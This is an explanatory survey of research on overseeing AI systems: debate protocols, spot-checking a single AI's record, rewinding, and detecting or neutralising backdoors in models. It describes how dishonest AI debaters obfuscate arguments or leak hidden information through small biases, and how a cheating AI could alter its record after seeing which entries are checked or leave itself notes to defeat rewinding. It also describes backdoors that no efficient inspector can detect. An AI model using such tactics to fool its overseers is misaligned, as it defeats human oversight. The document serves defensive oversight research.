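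Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with very able judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered discussion away from their weak points. The team therefore limited each round to a single disputed claim from the round before. Dishonest debaters then used ambiguous wording and later claimed to have meant whatever suited them. Cross-examination dealt with this by letting a debater question a copy of the opponent taken at the moment the opponent made a statement, so the copy did not know how the debate had continued. In the human version, a teammate who had read the debate only up to that point played the copy.

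Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (December 2020) that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. As far as they could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been studying. The team found no remedy for these obfuscated arguments.

They also gave a general recipe, which is easiest to see in formal logic. Suppose that a debater wants to defend a false statement F. They pick some statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, and make two claims:

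- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Together these claims imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of them is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. Nobody in the debate knows which. The debater can split each claim in the same way with another uncertain statement, and so on. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false.

An honest debater may also need a long argument in which every step matters. Barnes and Christiano mapped out parts of two honest arguments about physics, and each had around 30 claims before it was half finished. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on one of the final claims, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. The dishonest debater could also object that the argument must contain an error, without saying where. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument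 has to make the same objection, so the judge cannot easily tell the two situations apart.

This evidence comes from the experience of a small group of practised debaters, who had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. But their recipe does not depend on physics, so there is no obvious reason the problem would be limited to physics.

### A number with hidden factors

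Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a challenge number that is the product of two secret primes, to illustrate the problem. Suppose Alice claims it is prime. She divides the range of possible factors into a million intervals, chosen so that each seems equally likely to contain a factor, and claims for each interval that it contains none. If all million claims were true, the number would be prime.

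At most two of these claims are false, because the number has only two prime factors. Anyone who could identify a false claim would have made a start on factoring the number. If Bob picks an interval at random, his chance of picking a false claim is at most two in a million. Even if he does pick one, the interval contains too many numbers to search, so Alice can divide it into another million intervals and Bob has to guess again. The person who created the number could identify the false claims immediately, because they know the two primes that serve as its trapdoor, but neither debater knows those primes.

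This argument poses no real danger, because it is easy to test whether a number is prime. By Fermat's little theorem, if 77 were prime, 2⁷⁶ would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 77. The remainder is 9, so 77 is not prime, although the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 11. More reliable tests based on the same idea work quickly for numbers with hundreds of digits. A judge who trusts such a test can ignore the intervals. Barnes and Christiano used this example to show what an obfuscated argument looks like, and did not expect it to cause trouble in a real debate. They had no comparable test for the physics questions.

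### Planting a trapdoor

Brown-Cohen proposed a defence in 2024 that gives Bob a trapdoor of his own. Alice's argument assumes that she can tell whether an interval contains a factor. Bob can test this with a similar number, of the same length as the one in dispute, that he has made from known primes. In a small example, he multiplies 1,931 by 3,571 and asks a fresh copy of Alice, which has not seen the debate, whether 6,895,601 has a factor between 1,000 and 2,000. If the copy says no, Bob shows the judge the factor 1,931, which proves that Alice lacks the ability her argument assumes.

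For this to work in general, Bob must be able to generate problems that resemble Alice's sub-claims, along with their solutions. Alice must also be unable to tell the planted problems from the real ones. Otherwise, she could bluff about the real ones and answer the planted ones cautiously.

Some problems fail to meet the first condition. One example is finding, for a given x, some w for which h(x, w) is all zeros, where h is a cryptographic hash function. To plant a solution, Bob would need a pair x and w with that output, and a good hash function makes it infeasible to find one. In a slightly different problem, both x and a target y are given, and the task is to find a w with h(x, w) = y. Here Bob can pick x and w at random, compute y, and hand over x and y, which look like two unrelated random strings. Whether Bob can plant a trapdoor may therefore depend on small details of the problem,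 and the proposal left open which kinds of question allow it.

Another objection is that the copy can answer "I don't know", because even without seeing the debate it can tell that it cannot factor the number. Repeated answers like this would suggest that Alice doesn't know what the real intervals contain either, but only if the planted problems are about as hard for her as the real ones. Irving replied that he and his colleagues did not know how to state that assumption in a useful form. They were already working on a different protocol.

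### Prover-estimator debate

In that protocol Bob no longer has to find the mistake. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe each round roughly as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities that the sub-claims are true, including how they depend on one another.
3. Alice picks one sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
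4. The debate moves on to that sub-claim. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true.

Alice wins points in proportion to the size of Bob's error if she names its direction correctly, and loses points if she gets the direction wrong. Until the last round, Bob makes an error when his probability for a claim doesn't match what his probabilities for its sub-claims imply.

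Suppose Alice again claims that a product of two secret primes is prime, but this time she looks only for the smaller factor and divides the range into two halves. Bob is certain that she is wrong but doesn't know which half contains the factor, so he gives each half a probability of 50%. These probabilities add up to 100%, which is consistent with his certainty that one of the halves contains it. Alice now has to bet on whether 50% is too high or too low for one of the halves, but she doesn't know where the factor is either.

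If Alice keeps halving the range, Bob's probability that the current interval contains the factor falls to about one in a million after 20 rounds. Alice could always bet that the interval doesn't contain it. She would win a tiny amount almost every time and lose a large amount on the rare occasions she was wrong, so her average gain would still be zero.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any fixed strategy that Alice uses, there is a Bob whose probabilities she cannot, on average, tell from the truth, and who needs only moderately more computation than she does. Their proof constructs Bob with a procedure that requires the right answers, so it shows that he exists but gives no practical way to find him, which training would have to do. The bound on his size also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in a round. This factor is about a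 billion for ten sub-claims, so Alice has to divide her claims into only a few parts at a time.

Bob also needs access to the same knowledge as Alice. In the discussion of the 2025 post, Irving explained that if Alice were a much stronger model, she might make arguments that Bob could not defend against. The protocol therefore compares two similar AI systems rather than having a weak one supervise a strong one.

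### What stability requires

Bob can also abuse his freedom to doubt. Suppose that Alice makes a correct argument with 100 steps, all of which are necessary. Bob says that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the wrong one. This lets him reject her conclusion entirely while giving each step a 99% probability of being correct. Alice knows that all the steps are correct, but whichever one she picks, she can show only that Bob's probability for it is off by one percentage point.

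For an honest Alice to win, her argument therefore has to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each sub-claim with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. The 100-step argument has ρ = 100, because a 1% chance of changing each step can make the conclusion certain to change.

ρ also determines how many debates training requires. Rewards grow by a factor of ρ in each round, so that an honest Alice eventually gains more from exposing Bob than she lost in earlier rounds. With d rounds per debate, training needs on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal about which answers are honest.

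If Alice has no stable argument, she loses even when she is right. The protocol therefore errs toward rejecting claims, but it doesn't distinguish long, correct arguments from obfuscated ones. In the same discussion, Elizabeth Barnes praised the technical work but thought it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She pointed out that the stability requirement excludes any proof in which every step has to be correct. She also thought it plausible that the honest debaters in her own experiments had used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

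Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could put mathematical sub-claims into a form that a computer can verify, and save debate for claims supported by a large body of imperfect evidence. It is unclear how many important questions can be divided this way.

An earlier version of the paper used a different definition of stability, based on conditional probabilities, meaning probabilities that depend on other sub-claims being true. That definition led to an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are co-authors of the version dated July 2026.

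### The sensitivity protocol

In October 2026 the three of them and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and states which are true. Bob can then win immediately by showing that her conclusion depends too heavily on small errors. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, using suitable probabilities, and the debate continues with that one. He never has to estimate whether anything is true.

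Suppose that a claim counts as true if most of the relevant papers are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, she has wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as support. Bob picks one of her supporting papers at random, so his chance of picking a wrongly counted one is at least 1/6 divided by 2/3, which is 1/4.

Now suppose Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim. A single wrong answer would overturn the majority, so Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the new rules, he can object that the argument is too sensitive, and she loses.

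To measure this for any argument, Bob gives each sub-claim a weight, so that every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is called the fractional block sensitivity. It is equivalent to the stability requirement, so it is also written ρ. If Bob picks sub-claims in proportion to their weights, he hits a false one with probability at least 1/ρ whenever the conclusion is false:

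| Alice's argument | Errors needed to overturn it | Weight of each supporting claim | ρ | Chance that one pick finds an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | 17 | 1/17 | 3.9 | At least 26% |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 1 | 1 | 50 | At least 2% |
| A million intervals contain no factor | 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 | At least one in a million |

Bob can therefore defeat the interval argument without knowing anything about the factors, but he would defeat it just as easily if the number were prime. So Alice has to find a less sensitive argument even if her answer is correct.

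The savings are large when claims rest on several levels of evidence. If each claim depends on 99 others, there are 99³ = 970,299 claims three levels down. If ρ is 4 at every level, a single debate catches a false answer with probability at least 1/4³, or 1 in 64, and about 293 debates raise this to 99%. In each debate, the judge answers one question and Alice answers 297 sub-claims. The number of debates needed still grows quickly with depth, since ten levels give a factor of 4¹⁰, which is more than a million.

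The sensitivity protocol also gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate, where honesty is the best strategy on average over many questions and Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's. In the sensitivity protocol, honesty is the best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, though they have not tested it on AI systems.

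### A limit on what debate can check

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. Suppose every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, the argument has d levels, and the questions at the bottom are all different. Any checker that is right with probability at least 1 − ε must then ask the human judge at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d questions. For ρ = 4, d = 3 and 99% reliability, the minimum is 63 questions, compared with 293 for repeated runs of the protocol. The limit applies even if the checker sees the entire argument and has an honest Bob to help.

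The proof relies on questions that the checker seldom asks. If the checker asks too few questions overall, it will probably miss some set of answers that, if changed, would always reverse the correct conclusion. It therefore behaves almost identically in two situations that require opposite verdicts.

This leaves out questions for which every argument the debaters can find is highly sensitive. Both debaters may know the right answer but be unable to prove it to the judge. The limit assumes that human judgment is a black box. Classical interactive proofs overcome similar limits by working with the code of the computation they check. Li and colleagues consider it implausible that this could be done with human judgment, though some weaker assumption about its structure might help, as one does in a protocol without an opponent. They also leave open whether Bob could make better use of his ability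 to solve the same problems as Alice.

### What a correct verdict can leave out

Even if the right side wins, Alice can use the debate to reveal hidden information. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a version of the 2024 protocol in which Alice reports a probability for each step of a computation. The judge has to tolerate small errors in these probabilities because human answers vary. Alice can therefore report slightly higher probabilities if some hidden fact is true and slightly lower ones if it is false. Each change is too small to lose her the debate, but the total information she reveals can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

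The same freedom lets a debater choose which true evidence to present and how to frame it. Holland and colleagues propose checking for errors that consistently lean in one direction over many rounds. This limits the strategy they studied but gives the judge more work, and the transcript could still contain other hidden information. Their results concern a mathematical model, so they show that the rules permit such behaviour but not that AI systems engage in it.

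### Tests with language models

According to Buhl and colleagues, AI debate has improved judges' accuracy in experiments where the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but by 2025 it had not done so where the debaters had little or no extra information.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes using an AI judge to train language models on mathematics problems with known answers. When a single model was trained to please the judge, its scores kept rising, but its accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Training with debate reduced this problem. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou describe what they call the first end-to-end test of prover-estimator debate with language models. They report misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

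Neither result settles how often obfuscated arguments would arise in practice. Irving wrote in 2025 that the experiments since 2020 had been too underpowered to detect them, and that he hoped to see more trials with human participants and datasets designed to elicit them.

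## Checking a single AI that holds private information

Debate needs two AI systems of similar ability, and at least one has to argue for the truth. If both defend the same wrong answer, nobody points out the mistake to the judge. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) ask whether an overseer (the person or weaker system that must judge an AI's outputs) could check a single AI without trusting it. The overseer can do this for computations in which a few wrong answers cannot change the result. If the AI also has to keep its data secret, the overseer generally needs help from a trusted third party.

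### Why classical proofs fail with an oracle

The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that one powerful prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any result that debate could establish. But its protocol turns the steps of the computation into polynomials and tests them at random points, so it needs the code for every step. If a step consults an oracle, such as a person's judgment, a laboratory test or the web, the protocol has no code for that step. Irving, Christiano and Amodei's theorem about debate relativizes, meaning that it holds whatever the oracle is, but IP = PSPACE does not.

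Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*, proved that no single-prover succinct argument covers every computation that queries the oracle, when the oracle is modeled as a random function. In a succinct argument, the verifier does far less work than running the computation would take. The result holds even if the prover and verifier exchange many messages and the prover has limited computing power.

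Chen and colleagues' intuition is that an output may depend on every answer from the oracle. Suppose that a program asks a random oracle a million yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of yes answers is odd. One wrong answer reverses the output, and a verifier can't tell from the other answers which one is wrong. A verifier who checks 1,000 answers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it.

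### Robust computation

A computation is robust if its output stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong, and ε-robust if that fraction is ε. When later questions depend on earlier answers, an early mistake may change which questions follow. An answer then counts as wrong only if it is wrong for the question the oracle actually received.

Suppose that a program asks a judge 10,000 questions, and that any false output needs more than 5% wrong answers. An AI that defends a false output must then have at least 501 wrong answers in its record. One random check misses them with probability at most 0.95, and 90 checks miss them with probability at most 0.95⁹⁰, which is just under 1%. Ninety checks would also be enough for ten million questions, because the number depends only on the fraction of wrong answers:

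| Wrong answers needed for a false output | Checks that miss them less than 1% of the time |
|---|---|
| More than 30% | 13 |
| More than 5% | 90 |
| More than 1% | 459 |
| More than 0.1% | 4,603 |

The AI could still cheat by changing its record once it knows which answers the overseer will check, or by keeping an accurate record that doesn't lead to the output it claims. The most efficient protocol that Chen and colleagues give for robust computations prevents both:

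1. The AI lists all the questions and answers and commits to the list with a Merkle hash, a tree of hashes that lets it open single entries later.
2. It proves, with a succinct argument, that the program asks these questions and returns the claimed output when it receives these answers.
3. The overseer picks random entries. The AI opens them, and the overseer puts the same questions to the oracle.

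Classical methods can handle the second step because the list supplies every answer, so the program no longer has to consult the oracle. The protocol is an argument, since a prover who could find collisions in the hash function could change the list. Chen and colleagues also give a version that is sound against a prover with unlimited computing power, but it takes more messages, and the overseer's work grows with the number of questions and the depth of the computation.

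They have another protocol, for computations that are not robust, that needs only one query to the oracle. It requires the oracle's answers to be values of a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so an oracle that changes one answer must change almost all of them, and checking one random point will very probably expose it. Any database can be extended to such a polynomial, but whoever runs the database must then answer questions about the extension, which a human judge could hardly do.

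### Which tasks are robust

Chen and colleagues begin with an AI that drafts a long legal contract. A person can judge each passage, and every passage has to be right. This task is not robust, because if one of 1,000 passages is bad, a single wrong answer turns a rejection into an approval. A person who checks 90 passages at random has only a 9% chance of finding the bad one. Searching a large program for one malicious line has the same problem.

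One suggestion is to make tasks robust through redundancy, for instance by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This works well for a single question. If 25 people would all give the same answer, 13 of the 25 answers, or 52%, have to be wrong before the result changes. Redundancy protects the contract much less. With 25 people answering for each of 1,000 passages, there are 25,000 answers, and 13 wrong ones on the same passage, about 0.05% of the total, are enough to change the result. Scattered human mistakes are unlikely to fall this way, but a dishonest AI can put all its wrong answers on one passage.

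A judgment about where most of the evidence points is a better candidate, if the result isn't close. In the debate example with three levels of evidence, if overturning any claim requires errors in at least 17 of the 99 claims below it, a false result needs at least 17³ = 4,913 wrong answers out of 970,299, or about 0.5%. About 900 checks catch a false result 99% of the time. The sensitivity protocol needed about 293 judgments, so doing without an opponent roughly triples the judge's work here.

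People are also less consistent than the oracle in the theorems, which always gives the same answer to the same question. If an honest AI's record differs from the judge's answers in 1% of cases, the AI passes all 90 checks only 40% of the time. A practical overseer would have to tolerate some mismatches and check more entries. With 400 checks and up to 10 mismatches allowed, the overseer would reject this AI about 0.3% of the time and accept a record with 5% wrong answers less than 1% of the time.

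Every version of the method also needs a program that specifies which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. If the AI knows of a problem that none of the questions cover, it can pass every check without mentioning it.

### Rewinding the AI

An overseer who controls the computer on which an AI runs can save the model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask a different question. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) calls a protocol that uses this ability a rewindable interactive proof. Cryptographers already rewind provers hypothetically, to show that a prover must know a secret, but here the overseer actually rewinds the AI.

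Suppose an AI falsely claims that most of a million answers are "yes", without having committed to a list of them. If the overseer asks about several entries in one conversation, the AI can adjust each reply to fit the earlier questions. If the overseer instead rewinds the AI to the same saved state before each question, it has no record of the earlier ones. Each reply then depends only on the saved state and the current question, so the replies to all possible questions form one fixed list, and the saved state commits the AI to that list as the Merkle hash would.

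Rewinding also prevents the correlated answers that a single server can give to encrypted questions, because a rewound model computes each answer from one question alone. Guan and colleagues prove that any multi-prover proof also works as a rewindable proof, with the same error. A rewindable proof can also be converted into a two-prover proof, but the error can increase greatly. If the rewindable proof has an error of one third and asks the prover 100 questions, the two-prover version can have an error above 99%.

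In their protocol, the AI records every step of the program and the oracle's answers. It encodes the record with an error-correcting code, so that the encodings of any two different records differ in many places. The overseer reads a few symbols, rewinding before each one, to check that the encoded record is close to a valid one with the claimed output. It then uses the AI's help to recover some randomly chosen oracle answers from the record, and checks them against the oracle.

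Three things can go wrong in one run. The overseer may accept an invalid record (probability at most 1/12), recover a wrong entry (at most 1/12), or happen to check only correct answers (at most 1/6). The chance of error in one run is therefore at most 1/3, and five runs, each from the initial state, reduce it to at most 1/243.

The main theorem covers any ε-robust program with S steps, n bits of input and m bits of output, as long as each question to the oracle is short compared with the program. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the costs are:

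- **Preparation.** The overseer spends time proportional to S + n + m reading the program, and can reuse the result for every input.
- **Each check.** The overseer spends time proportional to n + m + 1/ε and asks the oracle about 1/ε questions.
- **The AI's work.** An honest AI needs time proportional to S + n + m + 1/ε, so for a program much longer than 1/ε, proving the answer takes only a constant factor more time than computing it.

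The theorem uses no cryptography and holds even if the AI has unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues consider this an advantage because AI systems have begun to challenge cryptographic assumptions. They cite the claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis as an example.

The guarantee disappears if a cheating AI has any storage outside the saved state. A language model that sees only the text of its conversation is fairly easy to rewind completely, if the overseer also restores the source of its random choices. An agent that can write files, use the internet or send messages to other agents could leave itself a note about earlier questions, and restoring the model would not erase the note.

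### Experiments with rewinding

Guan and colleagues measured the resources their protocol requires on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their oracle is a small neural network that predicts a digit from six visible pixels with 59.4% accuracy. The program runs it on many random six-pixel views of one image and reports whether most of the predictions match a proposed digit. The team ran the protocol on 50 images, with between 2⁸ and 2²⁶ views, and set the chance of accepting a false output at about one in a trillion.

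The overseer needed a median of about 76 oracle queries at every size, while the largest program makes 67 million. Reversing the result for a typical image would have required changing about 31% of the guesses, and 77 random checks miss a fault that large with a probability of only about 2⁻⁴¹. Above about seven million views, the overseer used less computing time than running the program directly, and at 2²⁶ views it used an eighth as much. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct computation at the larger sizes.

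These figures measure how much work the protocol takes in favourable cases, because the researchers chose images whose results were already robust. They also point out that an overseer could estimate a simple majority without a prover by sampling about as many views itself. The protocol becomes useful when a program processes the answers further or uses them to determine later questions, and these programs did neither.

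A second experiment measured how much time rewinding saves. Flock is an existing proof system for large batches of hash computations, which involve no oracle. Guan and colleagues replaced its cryptographic commitments with rewinding, which made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. At the largest size, proving time fell from 19.8 to 10.6 seconds.

Part of the gain comes from a lower security setting. Flock's prover can retry in private, like any prover that uses the Fiat–Shamir transformation, so its standard setting aims to make cheating take about 2¹²⁸ operations. A rewound prover gets one attempt per run, so the researchers accepted an error of about 2⁻⁴². In both experiments the prover was an ordinary program, and the researchers did not count the work of saving and restoring its state. A large AI model's state would have to be copied for every restore.

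### When the data must stay secret

Rewinding gives the overseer too much power if the AI has to protect confidential data. For example, the overseer could extract the secret key in Schnorr's protocol by getting two answers from the same saved state. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) considers an AI that assesses from medical records whether an employee is fit to work at heights. The employer wants to check the conclusion, which depends on a physician's judgment, but should not see the records. In another example, a company wants to show a partner that a secret molecule passes certain laboratory tests.

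They ask whether zero-knowledge proofs can cover all such cases if the overseer is willing to do as much work as the original computation, or considerably more. The answer is no. Their counterexample is a table of random bits that the oracle reveals one at a time. Each row has a label, and the prover claims that some row contains only zeros. The witness is that row's label. Here is a small version with three-bit labels:

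| Row label | Real table | Altered table |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 110 | 110 |
| 001 | 011 | 011 |
| 010 | 101 | 101 |
| 011 | 010 | 010 |
| 100 | 111 | 111 |
| 101 | 001 | 000 |
| 110 | 100 | 100 |
| 111 | 011 | 011 |

The real table has no row of zeros, so the claim is false. A cheating prover picks the label 101 at random and runs the honest prover's program with 101 as the witness. Whenever the program queries row 101, the cheater supplies zeros, as in the altered table.

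A verifier that never reads row 101 receives the same messages and the same oracle answers whichever table is real, so it reaches the same verdict. But it should accept if the altered table is real and reject if it isn't. A reliable verifier must therefore read row 101, which requires knowing the label, and the label is the witness. With 128-bit labels, the verifier could never have found that row by searching, so it must have learned the label from the prover. The protocol is therefore not zero-knowledge.

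In the drug example, each row is a molecule, each column is a test, and a zero means the molecule passed. The partner can't ask a laboratory to test the molecule without submitting it. Even a spot-check with one question can reveal the molecule's whole structure.

The result rules out a method that works for every computation, but it does not show that every check leaks. The proof relies on test results that are independent and random, whereas similar molecules often behave alike. Chiesa and colleagues also prove that no protocol for the table can keep the verifier from recovering a complete witness, even though this is a weaker requirement than zero knowledge.

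Adding a second AI to debate the first can reduce the judge's work, but it cannot protect the secret either. If both debaters know the secret, the dishonest one can send it to the judge. If only Alice knows it, Bob and the judge together act as a single verifier, and the same argument shows that they must learn the witness.

### Signed answers

The verifier had to read row 101 because it had no other way to tell whether the prover's answers came from the oracle. A signed oracle digitally signs each question together with its answer, so anyone with the public key can check the signature without querying the oracle again. Alessandro Chiesa and Eran Tromer introduced the idea for random oracles in 2010.

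The AI keeps the signed answers to itself, because handing them over would reveal the questions and, with them, the secret. It gives a zero-knowledge proof that it holds confidential data and a list of validly signed answers with which the program accepts. This claim no longer involves an oracle, so the standard methods apply. To prove a false claim, the AI would have to forge a signature. Chiesa and colleagues show that this works for every computation, with little work for the verifier, if hash functions exist for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output.

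The method can handle the 1,000-passage contract because the computation doesn't have to be robust, but it doesn't save the human judge any work. An AI that predicts a judge's answers well can prepare for a spot-check without asking every question. It can't predict signatures, though, so the judge has to read all 1,000 passages and sign a verdict on each.

The overseer also has to trust whoever signs the answers. The signer would be the physician for medical records, the laboratory for a molecule, and perhaps tamper-resistant hardware for a database. The signer sees every question, including any confidential data in it, and must keep that data private, sign only genuine answers and protect the key. Someone who steals the key can sign false answers and use them to prove false claims. The overseer could not find the false answers by inspecting the proof, because it hides the entire list.

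## When hidden behaviour in a model can be detected

An overseer who holds a model's weights can see every number that determines its answers, but may still not know what it will do on an unusual input. A backdoor is a change that makes a model behave differently on certain inputs, called triggers, and almost the same on all others. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that, under cryptographic assumptions, some models can carry hidden behaviour that no efficient inspector can detect.

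The overseer can still check whether a particular input is a trigger when it arrives. For some tasks, the overseer can also use the model in a way that removes a backdoor's effect without finding the backdoor.

### A game between attacker and defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, describe the first approach as a game. It concerns a class of functions that answer yes or no, such as all decision trees up to a certain size:

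1. The attacker chooses a function f from the class and a probability distribution over inputs.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but a random input may reveal a disagreement with probability at most ε.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with the trigger.
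5. The defender says which of the two it was.

The defender sees the function's full description and can run it on random inputs, but has no copy of the original function f to compare it with. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. A defender who guesses at random wins half the time.

An attacker who could choose the trigger could take two functions that differ on a single input and treat either one as the original. The order of the steps also matters. Suppose each function in the class answers yes on exactly one input, and all inputs are equally likely. An attacker who knew the trigger x* before choosing the original function f could pick the f that answers yes only on x*, and an altered function f* that answers yes only on some other input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function that answers yes on one random input, and would almost certainly be checking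 a different input. In the actual game, the attacker chooses f before learning x*, so f almost certainly answers no on x*. The altered function must then answer yes there, so the defender can reject every yes.

### The threshold for an unlimited defender

A defender with unlimited time can win if the alteration is small enough. How small it must be depends on the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension of the function class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class's functions can produce every possible pattern of answers.

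For example, rules that output yes for every number from some threshold upwards have a VC dimension of 1. They can give either answer for a single number, but no such rule outputs yes for the smaller of two numbers and no for the larger. Rules that output yes only inside an interval have a VC dimension of 2. They can produce all four patterns of answers on two numbers, but not yes, no, yes on three numbers in increasing order. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a summary of the work on the game for a wider audience, says that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of weights.

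If d is the VC dimension, the defender's chance of winning approaches certainty exactly when ε is small compared with 1/d. The proof gives explicit limits. Some defender wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and the attacker can hold any defender to 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, except that guessing always achieves one half. For d = 1,000, the limits are:

| ε | The best defender wins at least | The best defender wins at most |
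|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 50.05% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 98.5% | 99.95% |

In the first row, the attacker uses about 1,000 inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible and picks a pattern at random. Changing one answer gives another pattern that looks just as ordinary.

In the last row, the defender tries to predict what f would have answered on the input in question:

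1. The defender runs the function on 200,000 random inputs and uses the answers to predict its answer on this one. Even if the function is f*, there is at least an 80% chance that it agrees with f on the whole sample. A prediction based on f's answers is wrong for at most about one input in 200.
2. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote, so that the occasional contaminated sample does no harm.
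3. If the vote disagrees with the function's actual answer, the defender declares the input a trigger.

A larger sample would make each prediction more accurate, but it would also be more likely to include an altered answer.

### Defenders with limited time

The prediction method in this proof takes exponential time, but a fast learning algorithm can replace it where one exists. A class of functions is efficiently learnable if an efficient algorithm can use random examples of any function in the class to produce a rule that is very probably right on almost all inputs. Every efficiently learnable class therefore has an efficient defence if ε is smaller than one over a suitable polynomial.

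The converse is false, at least in an idealised setting where programs can consult a random function. Nobody can efficiently learn a random function from examples. But in a suitable collection of random functions, any two differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no f* close enough to f.

Christiano and colleagues also prove that the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates, has no efficient defence if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites a program so that no efficient test can tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size it came from. Under these assumptions, an efficient defender does only negligibly better than a coin flip at telling f from f*, even when given the whole circuit and the trigger, the one input on which they differ. The result matters for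 AI because such circuits are essentially as expressive as neural networks.

A defender with unlimited time would almost always win against the same attacker. If R bits can describe any circuit in the class, the class has at most 2ᴿ circuits, so its VC dimension is at most R. When all n-bit inputs are equally likely, a difference on one input makes ε only 1/2ⁿ. The circuit therefore contains enough information to expose the trigger, just as a public key determines its secret, but extracting that information takes too long.

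Filters that screen a model's inputs or outputs have related limits. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that, under cryptographic assumptions, a filter much weaker than the model it screens cannot always detect harmful prompts.

### Decision trees

A decision tree checks one input bit at a time and branches left or right until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count the different bits the tree checks on the way to that leaf.

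Take trees with at most 1,000 leaves, and let ε be less than one in ten billion. The defender rejects any input for which the tree checks 17 or more bits. This works for both of the cases the defender may face:

- **The original tree with a random input.** A leaf that lies behind 17 checks receives one input in 2¹⁷, or 131,072. Even 1,000 such leaves would together receive less than 1% of inputs, so false alarms are rare.
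- **The altered tree with the trigger.** Since the trigger is random, the original tree very probably checks at most 16 bits on it. Suppose the altered tree also checks at most 16. Any input that matches the trigger on those 32 or fewer bits reaches the same two leaves, where the trees disagree. That would be at least one input in 2³², or about 4.3 billion, which is more than ε allows. The altered tree must therefore check at least 17 bits, and the defender rejects the input.

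The defender wins at least 99% of the time and takes no longer than running the tree once, which is far faster than learning the tree. Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it examines how the function reaches its answer instead of running it on other inputs.

One might detect hidden behaviour in a logical formula by looking for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs. But Thomas Read found a formula with a hidden exception in which every gate receives every combination at least one time in eight, so none is unusual. Rewriting that formula in an equivalent form exposes the exception, so a better defence might rewrite formulas first. It is still an open question whether circuits with only a few layers can be defended efficiently.

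### Defence without detection

Goldwasser and colleagues describe a way to remove a backdoor's effect without looking for the backdoor. They compare it to washing one's hands, which removes germs without showing whether there were any, and credit the comparison to Or Zamir. The method relies on tasks in which the answer to one question follows from the answers to others.

Suppose a model should multiply its input by 5 modulo 23, but its user doesn't know that the multiplier is 5. The correct output for 9 is 22, since 45 modulo 23 is 22, but someone has altered the model to return 3 for that input. The user picks a random number, say 4, and enters 4 and 9 − 4 = 5. The model returns 20 and 2, which add up to 22, the correct output for 9. Only two of the 23 possible random numbers, 0 and 9, would have led the user to enter the altered input.

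Each of the two questions, taken alone, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 22, so an attacker cannot steer them towards altered inputs. In a larger version of this task, if the model is wrong on 15% of inputs, each attempt has at most a 30% chance of failing, and a majority vote over 101 attempts is wrong less than once in 3,000 times. The user almost always gets the right answer, but doesn't learn whether the model had a backdoor.

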